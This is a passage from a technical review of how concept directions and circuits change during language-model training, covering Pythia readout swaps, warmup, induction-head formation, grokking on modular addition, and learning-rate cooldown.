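On ordinary text, a readout from later in training can predict the next token better than the model's own. Applying Pythia-1B's step-1,000 readout to its step-256 states lowers the next-token loss by 1.50 nats, averaged over Wikipedia text in nine languages. In English, however, the same swap raises the loss by 0.73 nats. English makes up most of Pythia's training data but only 2.3% of the predictions in this test. For step-512 states, the swap lowers the loss in every language, but by only 0.06 nats in English.

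On Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000, the readout from the same step has an accuracy of 0.800 on the agreement prompts, and the final readout has an accuracy of 0.925. He and colleagues then used Procrustes alignment to rotate the final readout so that its rows matched those of the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 0.566.

The final readout works on old states because its directions have not been rotated back, so the two checkpoints must share enough of a coordinate frame for this task. If the hidden states and the readout had simply rotated together after step 1,000, the unrotated final readout should have failed on old states and the alignment should have repaired it, which is roughly what happened with the reconstruction in layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

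They need not share it for other concepts. The fall to 0.566 doesn't measure how far the number direction moved, because the alignment fits a single rotation to some 50,000 rows that have also changed individually. That rotation may fit most rows better while moving "are" and "is" away from the direction that matters for number.

Swap scores also depend on how each checkpoint divides scale between the final normalization and the readout. Doubling an entry of the normalization's gain and bias and halving the matching column of the readout changes no output. But a swap between checkpoints that divide the scale differently will give different scores, and no rotation corrects for this.

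Another experiment provides better evidence that some directions persist. He and colleagues identified eight features that carry the agreement margin in the final readout, and erased their final directions from the step-1,000 hidden states. This removed at most 1% of the states' length, but accuracy under the step-1,000 readout fell from 0.781 to 0.500. The model was evidently already relying on these directions at step 1,000. This fits the crosscoder finding that feature directions after step 1,000 keep some similarity to their final ones. However, the experiment covers only an eight-dimensional subspace and one task.

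### Warmup as a rival explanation

Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, which falls inside the reorganization window. The collapse in effective rank that Li and colleagues found also happens during this warmup. The output matrix may change quickly in this period only because the rising learning rate makes each update larger.

To test this, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had half the warmup, 715 steps.

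| Run | Median step at which features peak | Checkpoint with the largest change in norms |
|---|---|---|
| Readout learning rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Baseline | 64 | 1,024 |
| Readout learning rate × 4 | 32 | 512 |
| Baseline with half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 |

A faster readout develops earlier. It also shrinks the early gap between a probe for how common the next token is and the model's predictions. The final losses of all four runs differ by at most 0.06 nats. Halving the warmup changes neither timing in the table.

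That last result doesn't rule out the possibility that the readout's timing depends only on the total learning rate accumulated so far. During a linear warmup, this total grows as t², where t is the training step. If it alone set the timing, quadrupling the readout's learning rate should halve the times, as it did. Halving the warmup should reduce them by a factor of only about 1.4, from 64 to 45 or from 1,024 to about 720. Most of the saved checkpoints are a factor of two apart, so a shift of this size could easily go unnoticed.

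The checkpoint grid also makes it hard to test whether the end of warmup triggers the change. In the baseline run, the changes between steps 512 and 1,024 and between steps 1,024 and 2,048 are almost equal, and one of the three crosscoder fits places the largest change in the later interval. Halving the warmup moves its end from the later interval to the earlier one, so a real shift in the timing of the change would be hard to detect. The shorter warmup did reduce the early gap and lower the share of features classed as persistent from 40% to 1%.

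The learning-rate experiment is the stronger result because it directly changes the readout's speed. But each condition has only one training run, and the readout holds about 42% of these small models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The timings also come from feature norms. In three of the four runs, the rotation of feature directions peaked much later, across the longest gap between checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't establish that a faster readout makes directions turn earlier.

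## Induction head formation

The reorganization of Pythia's readout overlaps with the formation of induction heads, the best-known transition in language model training. Induction heads are attention heads that help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that they appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000. This timing makes them an obvious candidate cause of the early turn in feature directions. Nobody appears to have followed concept directions closely enough through this transition to test that, but the way the circuit works limits how its formation could move those directions.

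### The circuit on a repeated name

An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at every token up to it. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token. The head then adds a linear function of the weighted activations to the residual stream at the current position.

Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later returns to "Harry", and treat each word as one token. At "Potter", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the word before and copies its identity into the residual stream. Leaving out everything else, the activation at "Potter" is now

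e(Potter) + M·e(Harry),

where e gives a token's embedding and M is the matrix through which the head writes. At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from e(Harry). The best match is the key at "Potter", because that activation contains M·e(Harry). The induction head attends there, reads e(Potter) and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

The matrix M lets the induction head distinguish "this token is Harry" from "the previous token was Harry", which it could not do if M were the identity. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Birth of a Transformer* that even a random M works in high dimensions, because M·e(Harry) is then nearly perpendicular to e(Harry) and to every other embedding.

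*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second version of the circuit. In this version, the first head finds the earlier "Harry" and writes its position, and the second head attends to the position after it. The circuit therefore adds different information to the residual stream depending on which version a model learns.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia-1B lowered its accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads left it at 4.40%. The result was harder to interpret in OLMoE, where removing random heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%.

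### A phase change in behaviour

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then remained constant. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

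Olsson and colleagues also recorded each checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens and plotted the checkpoints along the two main axes of variation in these losses. The path of training pivots abruptly in the same window. The axes are combinations of losses, not of residual stream entries, so the pivot shows that the models began to improve on different tokens than before, not that a concept direction turned. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, for example, the models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

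One-layer models showed no bump, no pivot and little in-context learning, as expected if the circuit needs two heads in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues let each key mix in the key of the previous token, which performs the previous-token head's function, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning.

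The evidence for large models was only correlational and came from about 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several. Concept directions could then move at the same time without induction heads being the cause.

Later work has narrowed the original claim. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with HAPAX, a method that leaves out the loss on every token an induction head could predict. The model was much worse at copying than an ordinary model, but it learned tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital from examples of other countries, at about the same time. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6%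 for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues measured the loss difference only on tokens that copying can't predict, the sudden rise disappeared even in the ordinary model. The sharp rise that Olsson and colleagues found is therefore mostly a rise in copying.

The timing of the transition varies with the training setup. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, while model size makes no difference. In Pythia, the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400. The estimate of step 1,000 is based on only eight checkpoints per model, so it roughly agrees with this window. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled learning rate change at the transition in their own models, but in Pythia warmup ends very close to it.

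### Why the circuit appears suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences that showed two labelled images and then repeated one of them without its label, which the model had to predict. They shuffled the labels for every sequence, so memorizing them was useless. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time because the model had learned only to choose one of the two labels it had just seen. Accuracy then rose to 99.99%.

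Singh and colleagues developed a technique called *clamping* to find out which parts of the circuit cause the delay. They fix some activations throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce, so the model has to learn only the rest.

| Part supplied from the start | How the model learns the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Suddenly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Suddenly, in a similar way |
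| The whole previous-token head | Suddenly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then suddenly, over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Everything except copying | Smoothly, with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits have to develop together: the previous-token head, query-key matching, and copying. Each develops smoothly once the other two work, but is of little use without them.

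This is the plateau of the two-weight network, with a third weight in the product. Suppose three weights start at 0.1 and their product has to reach 1. Under gradient flow, the product takes 9.1 time units to reach 0.5. The time falls to 2.3 units if one weight is fixed at 1 from the start, and to 0.6 if two are fixed, in which case there is no plateau.

The three parts also depend on the data in different ways. More kinds of image slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole transition.

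The product explains the plateau, but not how learning gets started when attention is still spread evenly over the context. Bietti and colleagues answer this by treating each weight matrix as an associative memory,

W = α₁·v₁u₁ᵀ + α₂·v₂u₂ᵀ + …

*Birth of a Transformer: A Memory Viewpoint* (Bietti et al., 2023) describes a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of characters in which a few trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence, but a different one in the next. The paper treats a weight matrix as a sum of associations α_i v_i u_iᵀ, each of which maps an input vector u_i to an output vector v_i with strength α_i. If the input vectors have unit length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, multiplying the matrix by u₁ gives approximately α₁v₁, and training can strengthen each association separately.

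At the start of training, the second head returns roughly the average of everything in the context. That average contains a weak signal, because the right answer must have occurred earlier, while any other character may not have. The signal is enough for the output matrix to learn to copy. Once it can copy, attending to the right character lowers the loss, so the second head's keys begin to learn, and then the first head's. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix, training the keys achieved nothing. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to produce the circuit.

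Both accounts imply that induction heads form suddenly after gradual preparation, and a study of training data supports this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in the transition window were masked.

### Room for a new subspace

The circuit needs a place to store M·e(Harry) and a head that reads it, but it doesn't need any existing direction to rotate. Bietti and colleagues froze M and all the embeddings at random values, and their model still learned the task almost perfectly. An induction head can therefore form without any change to the token embeddings.

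*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. It describes a minimal transformer with 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly faster than usual. However, these are small models trained on artificial tasks, and a language model's embeddings can change during training.

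A language model's residual stream may also have no unused dimensions. Each head in Pythia-160M can write to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, but the 12 heads in a layer can together write to all of them. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes this counting argument for transformers in general and concludes that many heads must interact with those in the previous layer. If the new subspace overlaps with an old concept direction, the previous-token head's output will add noise to that concept's score. Training may reduce this interference by moving the old direction away from the new subspace.

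A typical concept direction would have to turn by about 17° to avoid the 64-dimensional subspace that a previous-token head writes to, because a random direction has on average one twelfth of its squared length in such a subspace. If three of these heads wrote to separate subspaces, avoiding all three would turn it by about 30°. Both angles are far smaller than the nearly perpendicular ones in the crosscoder study, although a concept that lies mostly inside the new subspace would have to turn further. Later heads can also learn to ignore what they don't need, which is easier than moving the concept directions.

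### Other ways for a direction to move

Even without interference, a class-mean direction can turn by addition, because the previous-token head writes at every position. Plural nouns often follow "many" or "these", and singular nouns often follow "a". Once the head has formed, the difference between the two class means therefore contains a new part,

M·(average embedding of the word before a plural noun − the same average for singular nouns).

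If the new part is half as long as the old difference and perpendicular to it, the direction turns by 27°. One can check for this by choosing singular and plural examples with the same preceding words, which removes the new part.

The model may also start to compute a concept from different information. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to label items by a rule it had to infer from examples. It first predicted the label from the item alone, with 30–40% accuracy. It then also used which labels appeared in the examples, and reached about 75%. Finally, it used the pairing of items with labels and reached 100%. A concept such as "the correct label is 7" stays the same throughout, but different heads supply the evidence for it and may write it in different directions. Minegishi and colleagues measured attention patterns, so it is unknown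 whether the directions changed. In models with several heads per layer, the attention patterns still changed abruptly while accuracy rose more smoothly, so a smooth accuracy curve doesn't rule out an abrupt change in attention patterns.

When induction heads form, the directions most likely to change are those of concepts that concern the next token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found 586 features that owe at least 60% of their decoder weight to a single induction head. The paper calls its selection method crude, and it examined a fully trained model, so we don't know when these features appeared. But if a concept came to rely on many such features, its direction would gain a large new component.

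Normalization can also turn a direction. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes each step of the induction circuit as using its own independent subspace. Normalization weakens this independence because adding a new component shrinks all the others. If the new component is perpendicular to the activation and half as long, it shrinks them by 11%. If this happens equally in both classes, the difference between their normalized means gets shorter but doesn't turn.

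The difference between the two class means changes direction if one mean shrinks more than the other. Suppose the means share a component of length 5 and differ by 1 at right angles to it. Shrinking one mean by 10% adds 0.5 to the difference along the shared component, which turns the difference by 28°.

### Measurements that come close

Several studies have checkpoints from around the time induction heads form, and several follow concepts through training, but none seems to do both and report the angles between a concept's directions at different checkpoints.

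*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracks the weights of individual heads through 22 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. One of its measures captures a weight pattern characteristic of previous-token heads. The head that would become the main previous-token head ranked in the bottom 4% on this measure at step 512 and around the top tenth by step 1,000. This is a sudden change in how one head attends, but the measure doesn't track the angles between activations.

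*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) fits probes to OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps, but only one of those checkpoints would fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) uses eight checkpoints per model and explicitly makes no claim about what happens between them. Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart for *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which retrained Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps to measure how training examples influence one another.

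The closest measurement is still that of Hoogland and colleagues, who found that the two layers' heads begin to share a subspace before the circuit works. The subspace they measured is the circuit's own. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) studies this "bridge subspace" in language models but does not explain how it emerges during training.

### A test with and without induction heads

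A decisive test would take two models that differ only in whether they form induction heads and track concepts unrelated to copying in both. Şahin and colleagues have already trained most of the models this requires. Their models follow Pythia's training configuration, share a random seed and have a checkpoint every 100 steps, so about a dozen checkpoints fall within the expected window. They also trained a control that omits the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

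| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens omitted | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Copyable tokens omitted (HAPAX) | 13.3% | 3.76 |

One would fit directions for concepts such as grammatical number and sentiment at every checkpoint, using texts without repeated phrases and with matched preceding words, then correct for a common rotation and compare how fast the directions turn. If they turn at the same step in all three models, the cause is something the models share, such as warmup. If they turn in the first two models but not in HAPAX, the turn is tied to learning to copy.

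That second outcome would still not prove that induction heads are responsible. HAPAX models develop some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and their training objective differs on nearly a third of tokens. Each main condition also has only one seed.

Changing when the transition happens would give more convincing evidence than suppressing it. *Patterning* (2026) does this in a small language model by changing the weight of certain tokens in the loss. Raising the weight makes induction heads form earlier, and suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevents the heads from forming. If induction heads cause other concept directions to rotate, those directions should rotate earlier when the heads form earlier. Clamping would separate the possible causes further, because it can supply a working previous-token head from the first training step without changing the data or the loss.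 If unrelated directions still rotated at the usual time, the formation of that head could not be the cause.

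## Grokking

Grokking is a rapid rise in test accuracy long after a model has learned to answer every training example correctly. Researchers mostly study it in small networks that learn arithmetic. In some of these networks, they have worked out exactly which directions the network uses to compute its answers, so they can compare the jump in accuracy with the growth of those directions.

### Adding with angles

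The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and subtracting a fixed number P if the total is P or more. Hours on a clock work this way with P = 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

A network can do this by giving each number an angle. With P = 12, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full circle plus 90°, and 90° is the angle for 3. The network doesn't store the angle itself. It stores the cosine and sine, which place the number on a circle in a two-dimensional part of its activation space, and combines them using

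cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B.

For 240° and 210°, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the result is the point at 90°. The score for each possible answer is the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The score is 1 for the answer 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and lower for the rest.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer that had learned addition with P = 113 from 30% of all pairs. The transformer used five circles, because one is not enough to tell 113 answers apart. On one circle, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. On another, numbers go around the circle at a different speed, or *frequency*, and the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When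 the scores from all five circles are added together, the right answer has clearly the highest total.

Five circles take up ten directions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the final layer's neuron activations that lay along these directions, the loss halved. When they removed that part instead, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Four more training runs with different random seeds also learned to do addition on circles, but used three or four circles with other frequencies.

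It is less clear why training finds circles at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a "lottery ticket mechanism" to explain how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes the question as not fully answered, since a network that can represent addition on circles won't necessarily learn to do so in training.

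### A gradual circuit behind a sudden jump

In the run that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000. They used two progress measures to track what changed in between. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only the frequencies the finished model uses, so it falls as the circular method improves. *Excluded loss* is the training loss when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the model comes to depend on them.

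| Period | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circular method was thus in place well before test accuracy rose. The memorized solution delayed the rise, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes it as noise that hampers the general solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute its removal to weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller. The circular solution needs less total weight, so once it works, the model can drop the memorized one. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

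Accuracy can rise sharply while the circuit stays the same, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the right answer's score, and for unfamiliar pairs the memorized solution adds independent random noise to each of the 113 scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the right answer gets the highest score about 8% of the time. At 0.4 it does so about half the time, and at 0.2 about 99% of the time. A jump in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the directions that produce the answer changed suddenly.

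The progress measures rely on the finished model's frequencies, so researchers can compute them only after training, although Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that tries all 56 distinct frequencies. Restricted loss changed slope when grokking began, so progress was continuous but not perfectly even. During cleanup, the weights changed sharply, becoming concentrated on a few frequencies.

### A collapse in dimensionality

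Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, reports a sudden change in the activations themselves. The main experiments use a network without attention that turns each of two numbers into an 8-dimensional vector, joins the vectors, and passes them through four hidden layers of width 128. The task is again modular addition, with P = 97 and 30% of the pairs used for training. Kazanskii ran the baseline with five random seeds, all on the same training pairs.

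The main measure is effective dimensionality,

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …),

where μ_i is the variance of a layer's activations along the i-th principal axis. Like the effective rank used for Pythia, it is higher when the variance is spread more evenly over the axes. Kazanskii also scaled every activation to length 1 and measured its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours.

According to the paper, effective dimensionality stays high for most of training and then collapses near the jump in accuracy, while distances between neighbours change just as abruptly. The effect is strongest in the deepest hidden layer, and the shallow layers stay relatively stable.

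The paper's own timings make this hard to accept as it stands. In the four baseline runs that grokked, the deepest layer fell below half its initial dimensionality after 19,100 steps on average, within the first 7% of the 283,400 steps before grokking. The plots of the last 20,000 steps seem to show a second collapse. If there was one, the finding that collapse "consistently precedes" grokking is not very informative, because almost anything early in training precedes an event so late.

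Kazanskii then tested whether forcing a collapse makes grokking happen earlier. The intervention, GeomDR, penalizes variance outside a layer's d largest principal axes, where d is a chosen target. In the main network, it switches on at step 2,000 and reaches full strength 333 steps later. Each entry in this table is an average over five seeds. Runs that never grokked are counted as lasting the full training budget (500,000 steps for the network without attention, 200,000 for transformers).

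| Network | Average grokking step without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, width 128 | 333,000 (4 of 5 runs grokked) | 6,800 (5 of 5) |
| Transformer, width 32 | 65,400 (5 of 5) | 34,100 (5 of 5) |
| Transformer, width 64 | 43,700 (5 of 5) | 139,900 (2 of 5) |
| Transformer, width 128 | 58,600 (5 of 5) | 174,600 (1 of 5) |

The first row shows a very large effect, and the penalty also sped up grokking on two other tasks, modular division and combining permutations. The penalty can clearly change when grokking happens, but it is much less clear that lower dimensionality is the reason. In the wider transformers, the penalty mostly prevented grokking. Kazanskii kept the target at 4 for all widths, which may have been too restrictive for the wider ones.

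Other results also suggest that dimensionality is not the specific cause. The network without attention grokked at about step 7,000 with targets of both 16 and 64, while stronger compression, with targets from 2 to 8, roughly doubled the time. With no penalty on dimensionality, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 brought grokking forward to step 27,200 on average.

A network can also lower the penalty without changing its effective dimensionality. For example, halving all activations reduces the penalty to a quarter of its value. Normalization limits this in the first network, but the transformers normalize a layer's output only after the point where the penalty applies. A penalty that shrinks the variance along all axes equally would be a useful control. Kazanskii acknowledges that the results don't establish dimensionality as the sole causal mechanism.

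### How a slow circuit and a fast collapse fit together

Gradual circuit growth and a rapid collapse can occur in the same run. Suppose a layer has ten directions for the circles and 100 for memorized pairs, and directions in the same group have equal variance.

| Point in training | Variance of each circular direction | Variance of each memorized direction | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
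| After memorization | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Midway through circuit formation | 0.25 | 1 | 104 |
| After circuit formation | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| Midway through cleanup | 1 | 0.1 | 36 |
| After cleanup | 1 | 0.01 | 12 |

Effective dimensionality barely changes as the variance along the circular directions grows a hundredfold, and it collapses only when the memorized directions shrink. None of the 110 directions rotates at any point.

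This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues saw in the weights, but nobody appears to have tested it by measuring both circuit progress and activation dimensionality in one run. The two studies used different architectures and different values of P. Kazanskii's early halving also doesn't fit well, since it would place much of the cleanup more than 200,000 steps before grokking.

### What a probe would see

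No individual direction turns in this example, but a concept's direction might, because it can combine memorized and circular parts. Take the concept "the answer lies in the right half of the first circle", and suppose that early in training the difference between the two class means consists only of a memorized part of length 1. A circular part at right angles to it then grows to length 1, which turns the direction by 45°. During cleanup the memorized part shrinks to 0.1, which turns the direction by another 39°.

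If these changes took as long as the periods in Nanda and colleagues' run, the direction would turn at an average rate of 0.0056° per epoch during circuit formation and 0.0085° during cleanup. It would complete more than half of its turn before test accuracy moved, and would turn only one and a half times as fast while accuracy jumped. It could turn more sharply at some point during circuit formation if the circular part grew along an S-shaped curve. A probe trained during the memorization period and then frozen would work on the training pairs until cleanup, then lose most of its signal as the model began to generalize.

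All of this holds only for a direction computed from training pairs. If the memorized part doesn't separate the classes among unseen pairs, the class difference for those pairs lies along the circular part from the start, and it gets longer without changing direction.

The layer also affects whether a probe can detect the transition. No linear probe on the embeddings of the two input numbers can determine which half of the circle the answer lies in. Each input number occurs equally often with every possible answer, so the class means over all pairs are identical. The concept becomes linearly readable only after the network has multiplied the cosines and sines. A probe on the embeddings would therefore not detect the transition, just as Kazanskii's shallow layers show little of the collapse.

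The circles barely capture some labels, such as whether an input number is small (0 to 55) or large (56 to 112). Before training, the embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' model are random vectors with 128 entries, and a linear probe can separate 113 such vectors perfectly, whatever the labels are. After grokking, the best linear fit from the five circles explains only 0.2% of the variation in the small/large label, because the circles mix small and large numbers almost evenly. The probe could therefore fall from perfect accuracy to near chance while the model learns to add, unless it picks up small parts of the embeddings that lie outside the circles. By contrast, when a label splits one of the circles in half, that circle alone explains 81% of the variation.

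### Delayed generalization in language models

Longer training doesn't always lead to grokking, even in arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) extended one run to 1.5 million iterations. Accuracy on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction problems levelled off near 98%, while accuracy on the held-out kind stayed at 0%. Language model training differs even more from typical grokking experiments, because it usually uses each text about once and never repeats examples the model already answers perfectly for thousands of epochs. Studies of grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine memorization and generalization, and their results depend heavily on the definitions.

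In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalization by benchmark scores in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge, after briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions. These scores typically began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized many texts from the same domain. They conclude that grokking happens in pretraining, but at different times for different groups of data.

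The delay in the overall scores is real, but the curves that look most like grokking are partly a product of the analysis, which groups benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answers them consistently correctly. Accuracy within each group has to rise to 100% at that checkpoint, even if the model improves gradually overall. Also, when most texts appear only once in training, a low loss on a text may reflect what the model learned from other texts, so "memorized" is a doubtful label.

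The study did measure an internal change. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the texts' routes through the experts became more alike in most layers but less alike in the last. Route similarity correlated strongly with benchmark scores, but two quantities that both climb steadily over at most ten checkpoints will usually correlate. Routes also don't determine directions, because rotating the activations and the router's weights together would leave every route unchanged.

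Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of this comes from pretraining. They instead test grammar directly, without fine-tuning. A model passes a test item if it assigns a higher probability to "Paula references Robert" than to "Paula reference Robert". They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and divided the items by whether the crucial phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text.

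For five kinds of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy on the exposed items 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the unexposed items. The delay did not appear when the items were divided at random into groups of the same sizes. The researchers chose these five from 67 kinds, mostly by excluding those that models learned too early, too late or not at all. A sixth kind met their criteria but showed no delay.

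However, exposure may not cause the delay. Phrases that appear in the training text are likely to contain more common words, which could make those items easier even for a model that had never seen the exact phrase. Groups matched for word frequency would control for this, unlike random groups. The division also counts phrases from all 2,000 steps, so a model may have passed some "exposed" items before it was trained on the phrase.

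This study comes closer to concept directions than the one on OLMoE. At each checkpoint, Muckatira and colleagues took the final-layer activation for the grammatical sentence in each exposed item, subtracted the activation for the ungrammatical one, and averaged the differences. The resulting direction generally got better at separating the unexposed sentences, but it stayed close to chance for one kind of subject-verb agreement. Because the direction was refitted at each checkpoint, its improvement doesn't show whether it turned. The other internal measures, of attention and the spread of the difference vectors, don't show that either.

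The contrast came to occupy more dimensions, the opposite of the collapse in small networks. The effective rank of the difference vectors was higher after generalization than at step 100 for all five kinds. The two results are compatible because the rise was measured on differences between paired sentences and the collapse on all of a layer's activations. The rise may not be specific to grammar, because the effective rank of all activations also grows during early pretraining in Pythia, and Muckatira and colleagues' models may have been going through the same expansion.

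## Learning-rate cooldown, new training data and fine-tuning

Induction heads form, and small networks grok, without anyone changing the training settings. Developers also change the settings during training, by lowering the learning rate, switching to different data, or replacing next-token prediction with another objective. Since they know exactly when this happens, they can compare a concept's direction just before and just after the change. But they usually change several settings at once, which makes it hard to tell which one moved the direction.

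### Why the loss falls during cooldown

Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises to its maximum, stays there for most of training, and then falls to zero. If the last K of N steps form a linear cooldown, the learning rate at step n of training is

η(n) = η_max · (N − n)/K

during the cooldown, which typically takes up about 20% of training. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that this schedule performs about as well as the more common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from the end of warmup. Its advantage is that developers don't have to decide in advance how long to train. Its loss curve looks odd, however. The loss falls slowly throughout the stable phase and then drops sharply in the cooldown.

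Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop in loss during cooldown by comparing the loss landscape to a steep-sided valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, noisy gradients make the weights bounce between the valley's sides while slowly moving downstream. The cooldown reduces the bouncing, so the weights settle near the river.

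In a minimal example of a valley, with invented numbers, the loss is ½y² − 0.01z, which is steep along the weight y and slopes gently along the weight z. Random batches add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient along y. Each step changes y to (1 − η)y − η·noise, so y keeps fluctuating around zero with a variance of η/(2 − η), which raises the average loss by η/(4 − 2η). Each step also increases z by 0.01η, which lowers the loss by 0.0001η.

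| Learning rate | Extra loss from bouncing | Fall in loss per step from moving downstream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0263 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000001 |

If the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, 95% of the difference in extra loss between the two rates disappears within 150 steps, and the loss falls by about 0.023. At the higher rate, it would take about 2,300 steps of moving downstream to lower the loss by as much. The higher rate is still useful before the drop because it moves z ten times faster.

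The evidence for the valley comes from mixing the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions. Wen and colleagues found that the loss falls and then rises between two checkpoints from the stable phase, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley, but falls smoothly between two checkpoints from the cooldown. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found both patterns in a language model with 160 million parameters and in a small image classifier.

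A rival explanation from convex optimization theory gives a similar loss curve without assuming a river-valley loss landscape. Neither explanation requires a new circuit or a new concept direction to account for the drop, so a sharp fall in loss during cooldown is not evidence that any direction turns sharply.

### Smaller steps and less noise

Belloni and colleagues report that weight updates are much larger in the stable phase than in the cooldown. Their plot measures this only indirectly, because it shows the length of the whole weight vector, and weights can change without changing that length. But the result is unsurprising, since the learning rate multiplies every update and falls during the cooldown.

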